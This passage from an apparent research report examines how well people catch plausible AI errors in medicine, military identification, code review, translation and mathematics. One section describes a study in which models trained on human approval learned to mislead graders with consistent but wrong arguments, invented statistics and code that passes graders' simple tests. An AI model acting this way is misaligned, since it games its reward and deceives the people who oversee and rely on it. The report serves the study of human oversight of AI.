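The pathologists were also reluctant to change their minds. In 67 of 560 assessments, they crossed the 25% line to agree with an AI that had contradicted their first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the pathologists tended to resist such advice whether or not it was correct.

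Kahn and colleagues studied both kinds of mistake in a military task. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as its tail shape. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. The table covers the easier trials with an AI adviser, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

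| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Recorded as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

In the reported results, both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, and the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. The cadets still did better when Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The predicted chance of following the advice was then 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

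Skill may still explain some of the difference. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, which is close to chance. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to take advice. Five practice trials measure ability only roughly, so adjusting for practice scores may not fully remove the effect of skill.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to trust. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it, but the totals appear to include trials where the AI agreed with the participant from the start. The design would produce about 524 trials in all, given 236 cadets, five easier trials each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions. The table reports 516.

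A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the same answer would then appear to have rejected correct advice. About half of the advice was correct, so if the rejections counted in 44% of all trials did not include such cases, cadets would have turned down almost nine in ten correct recommendations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but weak evidence of how often either group rejected good advice.

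It also provides little evidence about near misses. The advice was either "friendly" or "hostile", so wrong advice could not be almost right. The design could not capture errors of omission either, because participants could revise their answer only if they received advice.

A caseworker who distrusts chatbots can reject correct advice without checking it, and will reject some wrong advice for the same reason. In signal detection terms, that caseworker has a lower threshold for suspicion, not a better ability to find errors. If caseworkers were checking more, they should reject more of the wrong advice without a matching rise in rejections of correct advice, and their results do not show that.

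### Experience, training and attitudes

Experience seems to offer some protection against AI mistakes. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists still rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly, more than twice the share for inexperienced ones. Pathologists with longer careers moved less towards the AI's estimate, as did those who were more confident working alone. However, Rosbach and colleagues measured movement towards all the AI's estimates, good and bad, so experienced pathologists may also have made less use of accurate advice.

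The caseworkers' accuracy was only weakly related to their years of experience and familiarity with the material. Those who thought the chatbot was more accurate scored higher, even though their impressions were almost unrelated to its true accuracy. This is probably because even the worst chatbot did about as well as an unaided caseworker, and most did better, so following it usually helped.

Training in AI did not prevent the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial from following flawed recommendations. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Cadets differ from the public in many other ways, and the researchers tested them in 2025, three years after they tested the public.

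The cadets did respond more to what they read about the adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when they read that it had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a well-tested adviser more would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the adviser described that way was no more likely to be right.

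In the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, where people made fewer corrections when correcting took extra effort, those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer of its mistakes. A favourable view could lead someone to check less, or to side with the AI after noticing a disagreement, and the number of corrections does not show which happened.

The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's possible benefits, but also more worried about its dangers and more doubtful that it is more accurate than people. They also followed less of its wrong advice. Their views of AI might not be why, because once Kahn and colleagues took other differences into account, a participant's opinion of AI did not reliably predict whether they would follow a wrong recommendation.

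## Do programmers catch code that is almost right?

Unlike doctors and benefits advisers, programmers can test an AI system's answer by running it. This exposes many errors before anyone has to find them by reading, but some kinds far more reliably than others.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant for a function that works out how many pages a website needs to list its search results. The assistant writes this in the language Java:

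```java
static int pages(int items, int perPage) {
    return items / perPage + 1;
}
```

Java drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers. For 25 results at 10 to a page, 25 / 10 gives 2, and adding 1 for the leftover results gives the correct answer, 3. But 30 results fill exactly three pages, and the function returns 4, which leaves an empty page at the end. With 10 results to a page, this off-by-one error appears only when the number of results is a multiple of 10, so a single test with a random number would miss it about nine times in ten. One correct formula is `(items + perPage - 1) / perPage`.

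Now suppose the assistant also leaves out the semicolon after the 1. A tired reader could miss either error, and the missing semicolon is a smaller slip than the wrong formula. But Java's compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, catches the missing semicolon every time because it breaks a rule of the language. The compiler rejects the function and reports the faulty line. It would accept the off-by-one error, which is valid Java, because nothing in the code specifies how many pages the programmer wanted.

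Compilers and tests therefore stop certain kinds of errors, whatever their size, such as code that is invalid, crashes at once or gives a wrong answer to a tested input. Reviewers mostly see the code that gets through, which runs, does roughly what someone asked for and fails in cases nobody tried. AI assistants seem to shift errors further toward this second kind. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) concluded that AI-written code has stronger syntax than people's code but weaker logic. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that earlier studies most often report functional and stability bugs, which affect what the code does and how reliably it runs.

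### How closely programmers look

Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026), in *An Eye for AI*, tracked the eye movements of 35 professional and student developers as they worked with an AI tool that suggested code. The developers never looked at about half of the suggestions. They looked at the others for about 0.9 seconds on average, and left more than three quarters of those unused.

Ignoring a suggestion is different from overlooking an error in it, because a suggestion has no effect until the programmer accepts it. By these figures, developers both looked at and used fewer than one suggestion in eight. In nine tenths of a second, a programmer can see that a suggestion is not what they wanted, but can hardly work out what `items / perPage + 1` returns for 30 results. That time is an average that includes rejected suggestions, though, and programmers may have spent longer on the ones they kept.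 The figures also don't show which suggestions were wrong.

Programmers may question an AI assistant less than they would a colleague. *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (2025) compared six pairs of students with seven students who each worked with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. According to Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), the students with Copilot were more likely to accept suggestions uncritically, assuming the code would work. The human pairs asked more critical questions and examined each other's contributions more carefully. Sven Apel, the professor whose team ran the experiment, attributes the difference to a degree of complacency.

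Another possible reason is that two people working together have to talk, so researchers can hear their doubts, whereas a student working alone with Copilot may check a line silently. The experiment was also small, and its main subject was how much knowledge the partners exchanged, not how many bugs they left in the code.

Tang and colleagues found that people examined code more closely when they knew that an AI had written it. They gave 28 people, mostly university students, three Java programs to check and repair. Copilot had written the faulty parts from prompts designed to produce errors. In a program for managing a zoo, for example, the code for a lion set the colour of its feathers instead of its fur and gave it the wrong conservation status. The researchers told only 14 of the participants where the code came from, and the other 14 often failed to recognise it as an AI's work.

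The informed group searched more, did better at validating and repairing the code, and reported a higher mental workload. However, the researchers had asked everyone to look for bugs, and every part of the code under test contained at least one, so the experiment couldn't show whether the label also made people suspect sound code. The informed participants also used Copilot more often during the repairs, which may explain some of the improvement.

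### Judging an AI-written check

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether programmers catch near misses in code. An assertion is a line of code that checks a result and stops the program with an error if the check fails. Some researchers hope that programmers could review a few AI-written assertions instead of a whole AI-written program. This would work only if programmers can tell good assertions from bad ones.

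Kaufman and colleagues chose 26 short Python functions for which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written both a correct assertion and a wrong one. They left out assertions that were invalid code or logically trivial. Each of 86 programmers then judged ten assertions, assuming that the function itself was correct.

One function takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. The wrong assertion rebuilds that answer from the first list but leaves the repeats in. It works when the first list has no repeats. But if the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1. The assertion requires two 1s, so it reports an error that does not exist.

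The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the wrong ones. They did better than guessing, because they rejected wrong assertions more often than correct ones (49% against 26%). If each judgement was a plain yes or no, these averages give a d′ of about 0.62 and a criterion of about 0.33. The programmers had some ability to tell correct assertions from wrong ones, but they leaned towards approval.

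That d′ is close to the 0.70 for people who read slightly fabricated chatbot answers without a warning, although those readers may often not have known the relevant fact. The programmers had everything they needed on the screen: the function, a description of what it should do and the assertion. Some may have scrutinized a wrong assertion carefully but reasoned incorrectly and judged it correct. They are less likely to have noticed an error and excused it, because they were asked whether the assertion was correct, not whether it was good enough.

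The programmers were also equally confident in both kinds of judgement, at about 4 out of 5, whereas people rating chatbot answers were least confident about the slightly wrong ones.

Adding AI-written comments in plain English to the assertions made no reliable difference to accuracy overall. Some comments described the assertion exactly, while others were wrong, too strict or too loose. People were less accurate with the poor comments than with the exact ones, yet those who read a poor comment were more confident (4.25) than those who read none (3.99).

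Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten developers to think aloud as they worked. The developers often compared the assertion with the documentation clause by clause. Someone checking this way can confirm that every part of the description has a counterpart in the code, yet may not see how the parts behave together. This resembles the partial matching that lets readers accept Moses in place of Noah, although the developers were comparing two texts in front of them rather than a text with a memory.

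### Starting from an AI's review

AI systems also write code reviews, which a human reviewer can use as a starting point. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers who had a median of ten years' programming experience. They planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, avoiding very obvious ones such as bugs that crash the program. One bug made a number converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. Most of the issues, such as duplicated code or documentation that no longer matched the program, did not produce wrong results.

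The developers wrote a third of their reviews from scratch and started another third from a review by ChatGPT. For the rest, the researchers gave them a review that listed every planted issue, and told them that an AI had generated it.

| Starting point | Planted issues in a typical final review | Issues reported, average | Different lines commented on, all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 7.7 | 484 |
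| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 11.8 | 371 |
| Complete review | 100% | 9.6 | 407 |

ChatGPT's reviews named 42% of the planted issues on average, and the developers who started from them added very little. Developers with no help found half of the issues. ChatGPT's comments seem to have drawn people's attention to the lines they mentioned and away from the rest, so that people made errors of omission, missing issues the AI had not flagged.

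The extra issues in the longer reviews were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of each issue from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the extra ones that people found unaided averaged 1.8, and the extra ones from ChatGPT averaged 1.6. Starting from an AI's review saved no time and did not make developers more confident.

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) calls starting from an AI-written review counterproductive, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Developers found as many planted issues with ChatGPT's review as without it, though they may have lost the chance to add the issues it found to their own. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the human reviewer has finished.

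### Who reviews AI-written changes

Programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub submit changes as pull requests, which others can discuss before merging them into a project. AI agents now submit pull requests too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from programmers and AI agents in projects that had both. The table gives shares of all the changes.

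| | AI-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by AI and people | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Reviewed only by people | 5.7% | 16.5% |

AI-written changes went unreviewed less often than human-written ones. But among the changes that were reviewed, only 8% of the AI-written ones were reviewed only by people, compared with 25% of the human-written ones. Adding the last two rows shows that about 30% of AI-written changes and 31% of human-written ones received some review from a person. The main difference is that the AI-written changes more often had an AI reviewer as well.

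The content of the human comments differed more. About 26% of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Duma and colleagues sorted the comments with simple text patterns, and their category for ordinary human review includes remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"). A change can therefore count as reviewed even if nobody looked for errors in it, and a careful reader who finds no errors may leave no comment.

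Other counts differ. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged AI-written changes that no human reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written changes. But for 40% of the AI-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had assigned the task to the agent. The comparable figure for human-written changes was about 22%. Whether AI-written changes receive more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

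*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. Reviewers may have been more suspicious of that code, or it may have had more faults to discuss. In the paper's own survey of 239 practitioners, respondents did not treat AI authorship alone as a reason to reject a change. How much effort they would spend on reviewing it depended on whether the change had a clear purpose and limited scope, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer for it. Both the analysis and the survey measure review activity, not how many bugs reviewers missed.

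### Plausible code and the "almost right" complaint

The software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that plausible code puts human reviewers at a severe disadvantage. Programmers who change unfamiliar code themselves won't get far without understanding it. When an AI writes the change and it passes the automated tests, reviewers can approve it in the mistaken belief that they understand it. People often misjudge how well they understand things, especially how something works.

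Spinellis adds that human mistakes have many causes, including lapses of attention, overload and ambiguous requirements, so a reviewer who thinks about the problem differently has a good chance of noticing the mistakes. A language model produces the most probable next piece of code, so even its faulty code looks right. Automation bias also makes reviewers less inclined to check it.

The argument rests on psychology and on how language models work, not on a count of missed bugs. Kaufman and colleagues' results support the part about self-assessment, because their programmers misjudged half of the wrong assertions and were as confident about those as about the correct ones. But none of these experiments compared AI-written bugs with human-written bugs of similar difficulty, and people were writing off-by-one errors in ordinary-looking code long before language models existed.

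Developers eventually notice many near misses. In the 2025 annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 66% of respondents chose "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite" as a problem they encountered, and 45% said that debugging AI-written code took more time, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reverses the figures, with 45% citing almost-right answers and 66% spending more time fixing them. But it also calls almost-right answers the number-one frustration, which fits 66% better.

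These complaints are compatible with Spinellis's argument, because people can complain only about errors they have found, and the survey figures do not show whether they found them by reading the code or after the program went wrong. A developer might approve the page-counting function, spend an afternoon tracing an empty page on a live website, and then complain that the answer was almost right. The phrase may also cover code that failed its first test, which would reveal the error without careful reading.

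Many developers' trust in AI seems to depend on whether they can check its output. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and 12% said they don't trust it for most work tasks. Stack Overflow reports that 87% now have some level of trust, up from 31% a year earlier, but the new answer options attach conditions to trust, so the wording may account for much of the rise. When developing with AI, 67% use it to generate code in areas they know well, and only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Developers are more likely to recognise a wrong answer in familiar code, though they may also use AI there simply because they do most of their work there.

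### Varying how subtle the bug is

Researchers would have to plant both subtle and obvious bugs in comparable code to find out whether reviewers miss the subtle ones more often. None of these experiments with people did so. Tufano and colleagues left out the obvious bugs, and Kaufman and colleagues in effect did too. Tang and colleagues used bugs ranging from feathers on a lion to a wrong default value, but they designed their experiment to compare people who knew the code's origin with people who didn't.

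Researchers have come closer with AI reviewers. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) used sets of five Python functions, each with one planted bug. One set had textbook errors, including an off-by-one error in dividing results into pages. Another set had bugs that broke conventions a reviewer could not work out from the code alone. One of these functions used AND instead of OR, so an aircraft became due for maintenance only when it had passed its limits for both flying hours and flight cycles, although passing either limit should have been enough.

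When the test was extended to four AI models, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how specialised the missing knowledge was. A function that charged a flat tax rate instead of using tax brackets was easier to catch, because the arithmetic looked suspicious. The percentages are very rough because there were so few functions, but they suggest that bugs can be subtle for different reasons. A reviewer can find an off-by-one error by working through the right example, but rereading the code won't reveal a broken convention to someone who has never heard of it.

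In a much larger test, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a real bug that people had found and fixed. The best reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging the change, but only 64.2% of those found afterwards. Bugs that human reviewers had missed were thus harder for the AI too. AI reviewers also had more trouble with less severe bugs and with those that required reasoning about distant parts of the code. This is only indirect evidence about code that is almost right, since reviewers can miss a bug for reasons other than its looking plausible.

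### AI reviewers and plausible patches

In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang tested AI reviewers on plausible but wrong patches (proposed fixes) in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* AI agents had written the patches for reported problems in Django, a framework for building websites, and all 90 had passed the tests of a widely used benchmark. Other researchers had since written stricter tests for the benchmark. By Shen and colleagues' count, 18.6% of the 14,446 patches that had passed the original tests failed the stricter ones.

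After rechecking the labels, the researchers counted 55 of the 90 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Anthropic models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the project's code and write and run their own tests. The d′ values below are calculated from the counts.

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | d′ |
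|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 47% | 6% | 1.65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% | 1.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 60% | 9% | 1.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% | 1.39 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | 0.80 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 64% | 20% | 0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% | 1.18 |

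With more effort, Opus rejected many more of the wrong patches and no more of the correct ones, so its sensitivity improved. Between low and medium effort, Haiku rejected more patches of both kinds and its d′ fell, so it objected more readily without getting better at telling them apart. These values are rough, because there were only 35 correct patches and a few unreadable verdicts count as rejections. In some reviews, mostly at low effort, Opus or Sonnet gave a verdict without reasoning first, and in all of those reviews they accepted the patch.

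Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches, but some of those acceptances may have been right. If a patch does everything the original problem report asked for, a reviewer that accepts it has not necessarily overlooked or excused anything. Shen and colleagues used an AI model to judge whether the report required the behaviour that each stricter test checked. The model's answer was yes for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches and no for 32. Without those 32, too few wrong patches remained to show reliably that extra effort helped.

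Opus also remembered many of the official fixes from its training. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches when its review drew on such a memory, and 46% when it did not. A remembered fix might make a similar-looking patch seem right, but those patches may just have been harder to judge.

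## Do more capable models leave errors that are harder to catch?

A newer AI model can make fewer errors than an older one while readers miss a larger share of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model makes 20 errors in every 100 answers. Fifteen are crude, and readers catch 90% of those. The other five are small and plausible, and readers catch 40%. A newer model makes one crude error and five plausible ones in every 100 answers, and readers catch each kind at the same rates as before. On average, readers would miss 4.5 of the older model's 20 errors, or about 23%, and 3.1 of the newer model's six, or about 52%.

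| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 answers | 20 | 6 |
| Crude errors that escape | 1.5 of 15 | 0.1 of 1 |
| Near misses that escape | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Escaped errors per 100 answers | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Share of all errors that escape | 22.5% | 52% |

People who use the newer model end up believing fewer wrong answers, yet the average error is more than twice as likely to go unnoticed. This is because the newer model has stopped making most of the errors that were easy to catch, while the remaining errors are as hard to catch as before. From the same data, a researcher would report progress by counting missed errors per answer, but a decline by counting the share of errors missed.

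Two other changes could eliminate the benefit. If the near misses became more convincing, the newer model would lose its advantage once readers caught fewer than about 12% of them. Readers might also pay less attention because the model is usually right. If they stopped checking altogether, they would miss all six errors, compared with 4.5 from the older model. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) combines all three worries: AI tools may invent less than they did, the false answers that remain are convincing, and people who trust AI more are less likely to catch them. The evidence for each worry differs in kind and strength.

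### Fewer mistranslations, a larger share missed

Machine translation provides a real case to compare with the invented calculation. In 2014, Masaru Yamada had 43 students in Japan correct Google Translate's Japanese version of a 486-word passage about Steve Jobs. Two years later, Google switched from a statistical system to a neural network. For *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (2019), Yamada gave 28 students with similar English proficiency the new system's version of the same passage.

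| | Statistical system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the raw translation | 31 | 10 |
| Major errors left after editing, average | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Share of major errors left | 22% | 32% |

The text the students edited had less than half as many major errors as before, but they left a larger share of them uncorrected. Yamada thinks this is because the neural system makes the same kinds of mistakes as student translators. The difference in shares is uncertain, and Yamada calls it not significant in the paper's conclusion. The two groups were different people, and with only ten errors in one passage, a single difficult sentence can change the result substantially.

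One sentence did account for 38% of the errors that the second group left. The English said that Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, "turned to" NeXT, but the Japanese translation said that he moved to that company. The translation reads naturally, and students changed that sentence less than average, so most probably overlooked the error. Another sentence said that Jobs "was credited" as an executive producer of *Toy Story*, but the translation said that he became a member. Students changed this sentence more than average, and some wrote that Jobs had invested money. They noticed that something was wrong but did not know enough English to correct it.

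Both sentences had also caused the most trouble in 2014, which fits the idea that the newer system mostly removed errors from other sentences. But it also fixed two sentences that the earlier students had often failed to correct, so it did not remove only the easy errors. There is also no sign that the second group relaxed. They rated the work at 79% of the effort of translating from scratch, against 75% for the first group, and the difference was not reliable.

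Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested how readers respond when a translation is smooth but wrong. They showed 89 people a series of machine-translated news passages, each followed by a human translation. After three good passages, one group saw a clumsy translation that was roughly right, another saw a smooth one that gave the wrong meaning, and a control group saw another good one. The clumsy passage cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31. The misleading one lowered it by 0.21, which was not reliably different from the control group. Readers also did not lower their rating of the misleading passage itself after seeing the correct version.

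Martindale and Carpuat did not check whether readers had understood the human translation, so the readers may not have realised that the two versions disagreed. The study also used only one example of each error, and the clumsy passage was so hard to follow that half of its readers got a simple question about it wrong. Some of the lost trust may have been a response to that confusion.

Neural translation systems seem more prone to fluent errors than statistical ones. Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, used software to look for sentences that were fluent but had lost the original meaning. The neural systems produced more of them, though they made up fewer than 2% of sentences in every case. The share was even lower after training on text similar to what the systems had to translate. One system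 rendered a Chinese sentence about crows teaching their young as "i 'm afraid i 'm not going to have to go to bed". That reads well but is a crude error in a talk about crows, so fluent errors are not always near misses. Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021), in *Machine Translation Believability*, found that how believable a translation seems is closely related to its fluency but distinct from it.

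Readers' knowledge also matters. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues asked 452 visitors to a language museum to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. Visitors read short Spanish messages with English translations, some of them faulty, and chose which of two pictures each message described. In one message, the speaker had stepped on letters and signs from many languages, so the correct picture was a decorated floor. The translation used "write" instead, which suggested the other picture, a wall of sticky notes.

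In a study by Xiao and colleagues, visitors with good Spanish noticed every kind of error in English translations from Spanish produced with models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3. Those with a little Spanish noticed clumsy wording but not wrong meanings, and those with none noticed neither, although the clumsy wording was visible in the English alone. In the last two groups, misleading translations led more people to the wrong picture, but the type of error did not reliably affect how confident people felt. The study did not compare newer systems with older ones, but its results suggest that readers who cannot understand the original would have trouble catching fluently worded errors from any system.

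### Answers in place of refusals

A model can also become riskier by answering questions that its predecessor would have left unanswered. Suppose an older model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and responds "I don't know" to the other 30. Its successor answers all 100 and gets 80 right. The successor gives more right answers but also twice as many wrong ones, and some people who would have read "I don't know" now have an error to catch.

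Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported such a change in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024. José Hernández-Orallo, who worked on the project, summed it up to *Nature* as "more correct, but also more incorrect", as quoted in Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*. When the researchers asked people to judge whether chatbots' answers were accurate, the participants were wrong between 10% and 40% of the time, according to Futurism.

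That range does not show that newer models' errors were harder to recognise, because it does not separate model generations or distinguish wrong answers from right ones. In AlphaGalileo's press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Wout Schellaert concludes that user supervision is not the solution, since people rely on the models too much and cannot recognise incorrect results. His conclusion goes further than the range supports, because a reader who is mistaken 10% of the time still catches a lot, while one who is mistaken 40% of the time catches little. The models are also at least two years old, and a newer one that declined more questions would reverse the effect.

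### Models trained on people's approval

When companies train a model on people's ratings, an error that raters spot lowers the rating, while one they miss does not, so the training could remove visible errors and leave hidden ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people grade the same small models before and after training of this kind. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

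In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct. They saw the model's choice and its argument for it. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than most people can read in three minutes. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The graders did not know which version of the model they were judging.

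| Task | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All judgements mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings from the same kind of task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The middle column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so the trained models did not mislead people merely by failing on different questions. The graders had not simply become more lenient, either. Their overall approval rate rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points, but the models' accuracy barely changed and mistaken judgements increased, which implies that almost all the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. The graders also spent at least as long checking as before. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and took slightly longer on the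 trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540). They earned more for correct verdicts, so they had little reason to approve an output after noticing an error.

The graders' comments help explain the change. Before the training, a model's argument for a wrong answer often contradicted itself, for example by starting in favour of one option and ending in favour of the other. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent, and some contained invented statistics that graders found persuasive. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test a grader wrote, but after the training some passed all of a grader's three to five tests.

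In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's version passed every test the grader wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier version failed the grader's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model's program was more convincing but further from being right, so it was less of a near miss as this report defines the term. Training had hidden the signs of error without bringing the program closer to what the user had asked for.

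The programming result is partly a product of the set-up. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because graders tend to write simple tests. A model trained this way will get past people who rely on such tests. Graders also had only ten minutes, so the study doesn't show how they would do with much more time. With the task-specific ratings, people judged more than half of the outputs wrongly, which is worse than chance. When the researchers instead rewarded models for being correct rather than seeming correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem came from what the models were rewarded for, and it need not grow as models become more capable.

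### When errors become rare

A reader may check less because there is less to find. Suppose a missed error wastes an hour of work, while checking an answer takes four minutes and finds half of the errors. If 20% of answers are wrong, checking saves an average of six minutes per answer, more than the four it takes. If 6% are wrong, it saves only 1.8 minutes, so a sensible person stops checking and misses all the remaining errors.

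In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a formal model of this tension between the quality of an AI system and the effort people put in, and tested it by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. The recruiters judged applicants' mathematical ability using data from an international test of adult skills, according to a passage from Ethan Mollick's *Co-Intelligence* that Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*. Big Think reports that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each résumé and followed the AI's recommendations, while recruiters with the worse AI stayed more alert and improved over time.

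This result is stronger than the one in the invented table, where people were still better off with the newer model. It may not be typical, because the benefits caseworkers that Gosciak and colleagues tested did better with more accurate chatbots. On hard questions about benefit rules, a good suggestion may have helped the caseworkers more than thinking less hurt them, whereas the recruiters may have had more to contribute themselves.

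People can catch a smaller share of rare errors without losing any skill or attention. In signal detection theory, the best threshold for calling an answer wrong depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs:

c = ln[(share of right answers × cost of a false alarm) / (share of wrong answers × cost of a miss)] / d′

Take a reader with a d′ of 1.5 who considers a missed error ten times as bad as a false alarm.

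| | 20% of answers wrong | 6% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Best criterion, c | −0.61 | 0.30 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 91% | 67% |
| Right answers flagged | 44% | 15% |
| Missed errors per 100 answers | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| False alarms per 100 answers | 36 | 14 |

With the more accurate model, this reader misses a larger share of the errors and slightly more errors in total. The reader is still better off, because false alarms fall by more than half. Someone who looked only at missed errors would think the reader had become less careful, although the reader has the same ability throughout and makes the best use of it.

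In visual search, people similarly tend to miss targets that seldom appear, such as weapons in luggage X-rays. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. The review that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests a similar pattern with automation that is always highly accurate. Rarity does not make the weapons themselves harder to see, but if a better model's errors are both rarer and closer to the truth, people would have two reasons to miss them.

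### Proofs by recent models

Mathematics is a demanding test of the most capable models because one wrong step can ruin an otherwise sound proof. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines an AI system that writes 100 research papers a day, one of which contains a subtle mistake, such as a misplaced minus sign. Mathematicians normally judge a paper's reliability partly by how well it is written and how it handles awkward cases. The author argues that these signs would not identify the flawed paper because all 100 come from the same source. Readers would have to suspect every paper equally and check an average of 100 to find each error. The author would prefer ten papers a day that are certain to be right.

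The same essay quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who feels less motivated to read an AI-written paper properly because it was written to be plausible rather than true. The recruiters apparently checked less because they trusted their AI, but Buzzard describes how distrust can also lead an expert to read less carefully, or not at all.

Experts have now examined many AI-written proofs, but mostly to find out whether the proofs are right, not how many errors a reader would miss. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) collects assessments of OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*. It identifies no confirmed substantive error remaining in the main results, though some gaps in the written proofs are unresolved. Several of the results have formal versions that have been accepted by a proof checker, a program that tests every logical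 step, so readers don't need to search those versions for a bad step. They still have to compare the formal statement with the published claim, and according to the audit, acceptance of a related formal statement does not settle every claim. A small error could therefore remain in the wording of a theorem after its proof has passed.

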